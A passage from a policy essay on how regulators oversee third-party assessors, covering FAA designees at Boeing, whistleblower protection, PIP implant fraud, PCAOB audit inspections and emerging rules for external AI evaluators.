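These routine conversations may protect a worried designee better than a hotline does. A call to a hotline is an accusation, and if the company learns of it, people will wonder who made it. If a designee already speaks to an adviser every week, another conversation doesn't reveal that the designee has a concern. The designee can also raise a doubt before it becomes a dispute, when the designee may still be wrong and would rather not accuse anyone. But these conversations take FAA staff time, and with more than 1,000 members in Boeing's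 unit, each adviser may have too many people to know any of them well.

The FAA's expert panel found that good relations with unit members could also lead agency staff to ask them about matters outside their delegated work, such as safety problems on aircraft already in service. These questions make colleagues wary and put the member at legal risk. The ban on interference covers a member's delegated work and complaints about interference with it, so it may not protect someone whose manager retaliates over an answer about a supplier. The 2024 notice told FAA staff to get information about programmes, schedules and corrective actions from the unit's administrator rather than from members.

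### Why employees distrusted Boeing's own channels

Boeing launched Speak Up in 2019 and later promoted it to unit members as an extra way to report undue pressure. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser unit members could go to with any concern about their work. But the FAA's expert panel found that employees were confused about which reporting system to use and when. Many doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers.

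Their doubts were reasonable. If only two people at a site understand a system, a detailed technical complaint about it identifies its author, even if the software hides names. Employees also could not be sure who would read the complaint. The panel learned that a manager who decided people's pay, promotions and discipline might also investigate safety reports, including those from the manager's own part of the company. It recommended a more independent process.

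Telling a manager is often the quickest way to get something fixed, and in a healthy team it is probably the best. But the panel could not verify that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved concerns raised this way, and many never reached its safety management system. Five engineers could each report the same fault to a different manager without anyone connecting the reports. An engineer whose manager did nothing would also have no record of the warning.

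The panel recommended that Boeing document and track informal reports. This seems more promising than urging employees to use a portal they distrust, because they already report problems informally. But managers can't be relied on to log complaints about themselves, so Boeing would still need another channel for reporting interference.

Boeing also did not consistently tell employees what happened to their reports. Silence discourages further reports even if the company has fixed the problem, because the employee sees only the risk of having spoken. The panel suggested that Boeing look for improvements even when an investigation does not substantiate a complaint of interference. A designee may have been wrong about a manager's motives but right that an impossible deadline was distorting the work.

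### Confidential reports to NASA

Pilots have been able to report problems to a body outside both their employer and the regulator since 1976. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier and had told their airline, but no warning reached the TWA crew. The FAA started a reporting programme the following year. It soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the programme.

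NASA's analysts read each report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System and may call the reporter for more detail. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name and remove identifying details before sharing the report. The FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has no other recent violation, but it doesn't promise this for accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

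This arrangement would help a unit member under pressure much less, because the waiver protects reporters from the FAA and the unit member fears an employer. Since names are removed from the reports, the FAA also can't tell which manager to investigate. Such a system is better suited to revealing patterns, such as unit members at several companies describing the same pressure in the last weeks before a delivery.

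Britain's CHIRP, a charity that runs a similar programme, can do more about an individual case. If the reporter agrees, CHIRP takes the concern to the company or the regulator without giving the reporter's name. The company can then investigate, though it may still guess who complained if the team is small.

### Joint programmes with unions

American airlines and some manufacturers run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which a committee from the company, the FAA and usually a union reviews employees' reports. The committee decides by consensus. If it accepts a report, the company and the FAA agree not to punish the employee for an honest mistake, but the programme excludes crimes and deliberate disregard for safety. Two voluntary programmes collect reports from people who work in air traffic services, and the FAA has shielded these reports from public disclosure so that staff will be more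 willing to file them.

Boeing had such an agreement with the FAA and the machinists' union in Washington state when the expert panel visited. The panel found that not all sites had a programme covering machinists, engineers and non-union staff, and it recommended one at every site. Most production workers have no union at the South Carolina plant, where the FAA had accused senior managers of pressure.

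The main advantage of a joint committee is that someone who doesn't answer to the company sees the report and can ask what happened to it. In the case of the two engineers, the union had to go to a federal labour board to seek that information. But these committees mostly handle mistakes that employees admit. When the complaint is about a manager, requiring consensus gives the company a veto, so the FAA would need to let the union refer such cases to the agency without the company's agreement.

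### Auditors who must report to a supervisor

Financial regulators sometimes require assessors to report. Under the EU's 2014 regulation on audits of banks, insurers and listed companies, an auditor must promptly tell the company's supervisor about a material breach of the rules that govern the company's business, or a material threat to its survival. The auditor must also tell the supervisor if it refuses to give an opinion on the accounts. An auditor who discloses such information in good faith does not breach any contractual duty of confidentiality.

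In the United States, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act must first tell the company. If the company does not deal with it, the auditor reports to the board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the board does not, the auditor must send its report to the SEC itself, whether or not it resigns.

A duty to report makes the assessor's position easier to defend. An auditor can tell an angry client that the law required the report, and staying silent becomes risky for the auditor too. But clients may hide more from an assessor who must pass on what they reveal, and auditors may persuade themselves that a problem falls just short of the reporting threshold. GAO found in 2003 that the SEC had received only about 30 such reports in more than seven years, a period that included the collapse of Enron.

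American aviation law also requires unit members to report interference, but those at manufacturers of transport-category airplanes must report it to their own company, which must then inform the FAA. Congress could require members to send the same report to the FAA at the same time. The FAA would then have the member's own account before it read the company's version, and the company could hardly blame the member for contacting the regulator.

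### How whistleblowers fare in practice

An aviation employee who suffers retaliation can also use a general whistleblower law, known as AIR21 after the act that created it in 2000. The 2020 reforms expressly extended it to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. The employee has 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor and must show that the safety report contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. An employee who wins can get the job back, with lost pay and damages, whereas the ban on interference only allows fines against the wrongdoer.

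The complaint process can be slow. The statute gives investigators 60 days, but either side can then ask for a hearing. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina plant, filed a complaint in 2017, and it was still unresolved when he died in March 2024.

The best-known study of outcomes under a similar law, *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) by the legal scholar Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees who report financial fraud. Employees won 3.6 percent of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5 percent of those that reached a hearing. Moberly attributed many of the losses to narrow readings of the law and to investigators who asked too much of employees. Some complaints were surely weak, and people with strong ones may have settled. Congress and the courts have since changed parts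 of the law. Even so, these win rates would do little to reassure an engineer deciding whether to speak up.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17 percent of the cases. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly. The researchers found no sign that employees revealed a larger share of frauds after Sarbanes-Oxley strengthened their protection.

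Reducing the financial cost of losing a job may encourage reporting more effectively than promising that nobody will lose one. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator when US states made unemployment benefits more generous. This evidence is indirect, because few Boeing engineers would decide whether to report on the basis of unemployment benefits, but it suggests that people consider what they would have to live on if they lost their jobs.

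### Cash rewards

The evidence for rewards is stronger. In American health care, an employee who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos compared parts of the country where court rulings had made such lawsuits more or less attractive. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined more of them, which suggests the additional cases were not simply frivolous.

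Rewards can also discourage reporting. For *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel surveyed more than 2,000 employees about hypothetical misconduct and different legal incentives to report it. When people found the misconduct morally offensive, a legal duty to report worked well, and a small reward could make them less willing to act. Large rewards mattered more when people did not feel strongly about the offence. Survey answers are a poor guide to what people would do with their income at risk, but the result is a reason to avoid token payments.

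Under a US reward scheme for car safety, an employee whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of them. In 2021 the US road safety regulator made its first award, more than $24 million, to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer who had reported that Hyundai and Kia were slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Hyundai had dismissed Kim, and the award came five years after his report.

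If the same percentages had applied to Boeing's $1.21 million settlement, an employee would have received between $121,000 and $363,000. Suppose an engineer who speaks up loses a promotion worth $20,000 a year for 15 years. Only an award near the top of that range would cover the $300,000 loss.

Rewards also work less well for designees than for other employees. The FAA relies on a unit member to decide impartially whether a part complies, and a member who could gain from a large penalty would have a financial interest in the answer. Colleagues already hesitate to talk openly to unit members, and would probably tell them even less if members could earn rewards. A reward for exposing interference would do less damage than a reward for finding faulty parts, since judging parts is the designee's ordinary job. Compensation for proven losses would avoid most of the problem, because designees could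 not profit from it.

### Stalled careers

Holding back someone's career is the hardest form of retaliation to prevent, because a manager can nearly always find another good candidate to promote and the designee rarely sees how the two were compared. The expert panel said that Boeing's unit members could still face retaliation, such as limited career growth, after raising safety concerns or making unwelcome findings. The FAA's notice does not include denied promotion in its examples of reprisal, though the list is not exhaustive.

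In the South Carolina case, the FAA could point to a refused interview and an earlier report. Most designees will have less evidence. A designee whose managers stop inviting them to important meetings may notice the effect only years later, when others have the experience needed for a senior post and they do not. The 90-day limit under AIR21 depends on the employer having acted on a particular date, and there may be no such date when a promotion never comes.

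The FAA's rules protect colleagues outside the unit even less. They can report interference they witness, but the statute defines interference only in relation to a unit member's work. An engineer outside the unit who supports a designee in a dispute and then gets a poor review would have to rely on AIR21, which is slow. Designees often need that engineer's evidence to show that the pressure happened.

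## Checking assessors' work and withdrawing their authority

Designees and their colleagues often have good reasons to stay silent, so a regulator also has to look for bad reports itself. It can rarely check every report, so it must decide how many and which ones to check.

### How many reports to check

Suppose that a share q of all reports is false and the regulator checks n of them at random. The chance that all n happen to be true is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false report is

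1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5 percent of reports are false, checking 20 at random gives a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one false report, and checking 59 gives a 95 percent chance. If only 1 percent are false, the regulator needs to check 299 reports for a 95 percent chance.

| Share of reports that are false | 20 checks | 59 checks | 299 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99% |
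| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

When false reports are rare, a regulator needs to check roughly 3 ÷ q random reports to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false report, where q is the share of reports that are false. If it checks 60 random reports and finds nothing wrong, it can be fairly confident that no more than 3 ÷ 60, or 5 percent, of all reports are false, but it can't conclude that none are.

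A few checks are enough to expose routine cheating. Under the old rules in Gujarat, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, so nine random backchecks would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false reading. An assessor who files 40 false reports a year, each with a 10 percent chance of being checked, is almost certain to be caught. But an assessor who gives in to the client only once, on the approval the client cares about most, has only a 10 percent chance of being caught.

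Random sampling can easily miss a single grave error. If one item in a project of 500 is dangerously wrong, 59 random checks have a 59 ÷ 500 chance of including it, about 12 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the regulator would have to check 475 items. The prospect of a check also doesn't deter honest mistakes, because the assessor doesn't know they are making one. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find an error like the four-second assumption about pilots on the 737 MAX, and the regulator has to choose such items deliberately.

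Time also limits the number of checks. If a full review takes 80 hours, as in the earlier illustration, 59 reviews would take 4,720 of that regulator's 6,000 hours, and 299 would take nearly 24,000.

### Random, targeted and unannounced checks

A regulator that has a good idea of where problems are can find more of them by choosing which sites to inspect. A second trial, which Gujarat's pollution board took part in alongside the audit experiment, shows how much this can matter. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported its preliminary results. The researchers hired recently retired engineers and scientists from the board to make extra visits, in pairs, to 481 randomly chosen plants. Another 480 plants had only the usual inspections. The researchers describe the extra visits as raising inspections from about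 two a year to four, although the recorded averages were 1.39 for plants with the usual inspections and 3.14 for those with extra visits.

The board cited the more heavily inspected plants for violations an average of 0.35 times each, compared with 0.15 times for the rest, and threatened to close them nearly twice as often. It did not disconnect their utilities or order them to install new equipment significantly more often. Pollution was about 0.1 standard deviations lower at these plants than at the rest, which is half the reduction from the audit reform and not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.26 to a rise of 0.06, so the trial does not prove that inspections have no effect.

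Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, attributed the weak effect to poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In the 2014 version of the paper, they estimated that the average inspection in the trial cost a plant only about half as much as usual, because random visits less often reached the extreme polluters whom the board punished.

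The factor of three comes from simulations with a model fitted to the trial, so it depends on the model's assumptions. It also does not justify leaving everything to inspectors' judgement. The 2018 paper found that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Inspectors who are free to choose whom to inspect can also spare their friends. And a regulator that checks only suspicious reports never learns how many of the others are false, or how well its suspicions identify false reports. That alone makes some random checks worth keeping, even though they find fewer problems.

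Unannounced checks matter most where people could alter their work if warned. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms, and obtained confidential lists through them of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG then reworked some of those files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case over this and cheating in its training exams. The board had chosen the files sensibly, but its selection was useless once KPMG knew it. A cooling-off period might have helped, since the people who brought the information had recently worked for the regulator.

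### Reading the file or repeating the test

The formula holds only if a check always exposes a false report. If reading the file exposes only half of the false ones, a 5 percent rate of false reports counts as 2.5 percent in the formula, and the regulator needs 119 checks instead of 59. If an assessor or company has written a consistent lie, no amount of reading will expose it. Repeating the test costs more per check, but it can expose a false result however good the paperwork is.

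When a regulator can't repeat an assessor's work, either because the test destroyed the product or because the report is mostly judgement, it can give the assessor a problem to which it already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues discuss the example of an employer who puts an extra $20 in the cash register to see whether the cashier reports a surplus. They thought the equivalent in Gujarat, asking plants to pollute more and watching the auditors' readings, would probably be impractical.

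Organisers check testing laboratories in a similar way, by sending them all the same prepared sample. A laboratory that recognises the sample as a test may take unusual care with it, so an assessor's response to a problem it believes is real is better evidence of how it normally works. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph presented European notified bodies with an invented hip implant whose file showed dangerous faults, and at least one seemed ready to certify it.

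### How PIP deceived its notified body

By then Europe already had a real scandal involving the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). From 2001 PIP filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use, while its paperwork named an approved gel from an American supplier. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that PIP had hired in 1997, examined and certified the company's quality system and the design file for its implants.

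TÜV visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and January 2008, and announced every visit in advance. During those years it never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV. Surgeons noticed that an unusual number of implants were rupturing, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French regulator visited the factory and found the industrial silicone. More than 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

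The criminal court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. It was much harder to settle whether TÜV also owed the women compensation. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that the company was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. The body had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2020 it accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body that had breached its duties.

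A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court annulled that reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris court of appeal again found TÜV negligent. An assessor could not have predicted this outcome during the fraud, so the prospect of a lawsuit was a weak incentive. The European court's rule has another drawback, because a notified body that looks less closely will see fewer warning signs and so will be legally required to act less often.

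The EU responded by writing the missing checks into its rules. In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made such visits compulsory, though only once every five years. During these visits the notified body must test a sample of finished devices or of devices still in production, and it may not tell the manufacturer its schedule of visits. For the highest-risk devices, regular surveillance also includes, where appropriate, a check that the amount of material the manufacturer has bought or made matches the number of finished devices.

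An unannounced visit every five years would have meant at least one during the nine years of PIP's fraud. The check on quantities seems even more useful for the effort involved, because it needs only invoices and sales figures, and a manufacturer that fakes one set of records must make it agree with the other. But each rule addresses a trick that PIP is known to have used, and another dishonest manufacturer can read the rules and look for different tricks.

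### Inspecting audit firms

Few regulators check assessors as regularly, or publish as much about the results, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Each year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*.

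The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers a review of 64 of Deloitte's audits. Inspectors selected 48 because of their risks and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four to study particular topics, such as work that Deloitte had sent to offshore service centres. For each audit, they read only part of the file, usually the most complex or error-prone part. They reviewed revenue in 51 of the 64 audits.

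Three of the 64 had serious deficiencies, meaning that Deloitte had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The clients' accounts may still have been correct, but inspectors often cannot tell, because they see what the auditor kept and what the client published but have no direct access to the client's managers or books. They are reading the file in the sense described above, which shows whether the auditor did the work properly but would often miss a client's fraud that had also deceived the auditor.

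All three deficient audits were among the 48 risky ones, and none of the 12 randomly selected audits was deficient. The random sample is limited evidence of overall quality, because even if 22 percent of Deloitte's audits had been deficient, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of drawing 12 good ones. The PCAOB also warns that its selection does not represent all of a firm's audits, and that results may not be comparable between years or firms.

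People compare audit firms' inspection results anyway. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports 2025 rates of serious deficiency of 5 percent for Deloitte and EY, 9 percent for PwC and 13 percent for KPMG. The rates were much higher at the two next-largest firms, BDO (34 percent) and Grant Thornton (33 percent).

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with serious deficiencies |
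|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that the firms improved so much in one year. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he puts the odds that the latest fall was luck at 1 in 14,000. That makes chance unlikely, but it does not show whether the audits were better, the selected files were easier or the inspectors were more lenient.

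Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board to remove some findings. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report before the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. The board dated all four firms' reports on the same day the year before, but this time the dates were spread over nine weeks, and EY's was last. EY's rate had fallen from 28 to 5 percent, and the board's new chairman used to work there. The whole process is confidential by law, and Kramer admits that this explanation is speculative. Inspectors make mistakes, so firms need a way to contest findings. The board could make the process easier to trust if Congress let it publish how many draft findings it dropped for each firm.

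### Whether inspections improve audits

Better evidence comes from studies that compare auditors with different exposure to inspection. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries, including China, that kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox concluded that American auditors corrected their methods after inspectors criticised their checks on clients' controls.

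Using the PCAOB's confidential data, Daniel Aobdia found in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018) that firms put more effort into an audit after inspectors had found a serious deficiency in it. He also found signs of the same response in audits that nobody had inspected, which is how inspecting a sample can improve work outside it.

None of these studies assigned inspections at random, and they measured quality indirectly, using signs such as hours worked or warnings issued. Some of the extra hours may have gone into documenting the work for the next inspector. Still, the studies used different methods and all found signs of improvement, so inspection probably improves audits to some extent.

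The PCAOB also gives firms a less usual incentive to improve. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them. In *Looking to the Future*, the board credits the prospect of publication with encouraging firms to make real improvements. In March 2026, it released further parts of an earlier report because a firm had not fixed its problems in time (PCAOB, 2026). The drawback is that, for a year, clients hire the firm without knowing about its faults.

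### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB may soon be doing less of this work. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The board's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025). The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). Disciplinary actions also fell, to 37 in 2025, and penalties dropped by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026).

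The board also plans to focus its inspections on firms' systems of quality control, with reviews of individual audits as a supplement, according to PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026). Demetrios Logothetis, the chairman, had already said in *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses* that those reviews would serve as "validation, rather than the core emphasis". The quality control standard behind the new approach takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

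There is a sensible case for focusing inspections on a firm's quality system. A few dozen files are a small part of a large firm's work, whereas a better system for training staff or reviewing difficult judgements could improve every audit. But PIP's case shows that a certified quality system doesn't guarantee good work. Inspectors who study a system mostly learn what the firm intends to happen, and they need to open files to find out whether it does. If the board reviews fewer audits, it should cut the randomly selected ones last, because only those let it estimate the quality of the firm's other audits.

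The decision may matter beyond accounting, since Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB that would oversee auditors of AI companies and could revoke their accreditation.

### Too few people to check

The FAA has had trouble finding the staff to check its designees, a problem the Department of Transportation's inspector general has raised several times. Hampton's 2015 audit found that the FAA's model for staffing ODA oversight lacked detailed data on what drives the workload, such as a company's size, its past performance and the complexity of its projects. An office overseeing a difficult company therefore had no good way to show that it needed more people.

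The inspector general's February 2021 report on the 737 MAX found that the FAA had still not implemented a risk-based approach to ODA oversight. Engineers in the office responsible for Boeing were struggling to balance their own certification work with checking the work of Boeing's ODA unit. When the same people do both, oversight is likely to be postponed, because a manufacturer is waiting for the certification work and nobody complains if an audit slips by a month. In October 2024, a third report found the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems ineffective and made 16 recommendations.

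At the time of the MAX, the office had 24 engineers and Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. As a rough estimate, if each engineer spent 450 hours a year, about a quarter of a working year, repeating the unit's work, and each repeat took 80 hours, the office could do 24 × 450 ÷ 80 = 135 backchecks a year. If 5 percent of all findings were wrong, the office would almost certainly discover some of them. But each member could expect a check only about once every 11 years.

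An office of that size could therefore learn how well the unit as a whole was working if it set aside the time, but it could do little to make any one member more careful. Doubling the number of engineers would still leave more than five years between checks on each member, so it would be better to focus on the members who make the most hazardous findings and check the rest less often.

### Granting and withdrawing accreditation

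In the EU, each member state has a single national accreditation body that decides whether an assessor is competent before it starts work. The body examines the assessor's staff and methods, watches it at work, and returns regularly to check on it. Accreditation bodies may not make a profit or compete with one another, so an assessor generally cannot look for a more lenient one abroad. Manufacturers, however, can hire a notified body from any member state, and its certificate is valid in all of them.

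One careless national authority could let a weak notified body certify devices for the whole EU. Since 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states have taken part when a national authority assesses a notified body for medical devices. These joint assessments check the authority as well as the notified body. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from roughly 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2018. Some left because they did not want to meet the stricter requirements, so we can't infer from the drop how many had been doing bad work.

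Gujarat's auditors had to renew their certification with the pollution board every two years. When the board struck off an auditor for inaccurate reports, it could also void that auditor's reports on other plants. Voiding those reports gives clients a reason to avoid dishonest auditors, but it also punishes honest clients, so the board is less likely to do it.

It is hard to say how often regulators withdraw an assessor's authority for bad work, because public lists of withdrawals also include assessors that closed or gave up a line of business. Withdrawal for bad work seems to be rare among large assessors. TÜV Rheinland, for example, kept its status after the PIP scandal, and Germany designated it again under the stricter regulation of 2017.

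Regulators hesitate to withdraw an assessor's authority partly because other assessors have to take on its work. If an industry has 20 assessors of equal size and the regulator removes one, each of the others must take on about 5 percent more. If it has four, the other three must each take on a third more, and some will have conflicts of interest that prevent them from helping.

Only four large audit firms remained after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice in 2002 and gave up its right to audit listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had practically disappeared. That same year, American prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG, one of the remaining four, over illegal tax shelters. They charged the firm with conspiracy but deferred the prosecution in return for $456 million and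 limits on its tax business, reportedly in part because they feared losing another large auditor. They dropped the charge after KPMG kept to the terms. Assessors can conclude that they are less likely to lose their authority for misconduct when few others could replace them.

Small audit firms have less protection against being barred. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, an American firm, saying that its fraudulent audits had affected more than 1,500 filings. The firm's clients had to find new auditors, which was expensive for them but did not endanger the market.

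Regulators can more easily withdraw part of a large assessor's authority than all of it. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed, Germany's audit regulator banned EY in 2023 from taking on listed and similar companies as new clients for two years. Existing clients kept their auditor, but EY lost business to competitors. The FAA similarly took back Boeing's authority over airworthiness certificates but left the rest of its ODA in place. Such measures cost the assessor money without stopping the industry, and a regulator that can use them is more likely to act early.

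A shortage of assessors can also weaken the rules. When the EU's Medical Device Regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under it. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to move to the new certificates. The extension was reasonable because hospitals would otherwise have run out of devices that had caused no trouble. But thousands of older devices stayed on the market for years longer under certificates from the system that had failed to stop PIP.

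The regulation makes it easier to remove a notified body. When a body loses its designation, its certificates can remain valid for nine months, provided that the national authority confirms the devices have no safety problem and that another notified body takes responsibility for them in writing. This protects manufacturers that did nothing wrong and gives the regulator one less reason to delay the removal. Another notified body must still have room for the work, so regulators could ask each body in advance how many extra clients it could take.

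## Appointing, paying and accrediting outside AI evaluators

When a notified body loses its designation, its clients can usually find another, but there are so few capable AI evaluators that losing one could leave a developer with nobody suitable to hire. Governments have begun writing rules for this small market anyway, and most of these rules let developers choose and pay their own evaluators, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors before the experiment there.

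### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The developer monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

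The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms the same way.

The accord initially had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other deadlines, none of which applies to the audit itself. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor may start work a month before there is anything definite to check. The auditor could spend that month advising on the standards, but it would then be judging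 controls it had helped to design.

The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which an accounting or security firm could do largely from records and interviews. The White House's December statement refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety", which requires people who can test the models. A developer could hire either kind of firm and say it had kept its promise.

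Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from stricter definitions, but the gap is real. Nobody outside the developer approves the auditor, so no outside body can withdraw that approval.

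The companies could improve on the accord without waiting for a law. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a committee of independent directors appoints a listed company's financial auditor and sets its fee. Under the accord, a similar committee receives the auditor's reports, and the six companies could let that committee hire the auditor too. Directors answer to shareholders, who generally want products released, so this would be a much weaker safeguard than having a regulator choose. But it would take the decision away from executives whose launch dates depend on the audit's result.

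### California's two laws

California has gone further in regulating the evaluators themselves. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject in September.

The enacted text of *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing a model's risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the tests they propose to use, so the agency will have to judge their competence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

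Under SB 813, the developer may pay a designated organisation at "reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result. This is a weak protection, because developers usually reward a lenient report by hiring the organisation again the next year. The agency must also consider whether an applicant's operations and management are independent of the company it assesses. The bill is less strict about financial dependence, requiring only that the applicant manage its financial relationships so that they do not affect its judgement.

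The second law creates a public registry. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with California law must register first. Registration requires much less than designation. The auditor describes its services, lists any certifications and explains its procedures, but the agency has no duty to assess its competence. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

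AB 1405 has the stricter rules on conflicts. An auditor may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee is allowed. It may not assess its own work, or assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for what the audit covers.

The legislature weakened the rule for auditors who go to work for their clients. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so they can start negotiating as soon as it ends. Frontier developers can pay far more than most evaluators, and the prospect of a higher salary may influence a report more than the audit fee does.

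Licensed accountants satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their profession's standards, so they don't have to comply with two sets of rules. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. But those standards were written mainly for work on accounts and internal controls, and the board may struggle to tell whether an accountant has tested a language model properly.

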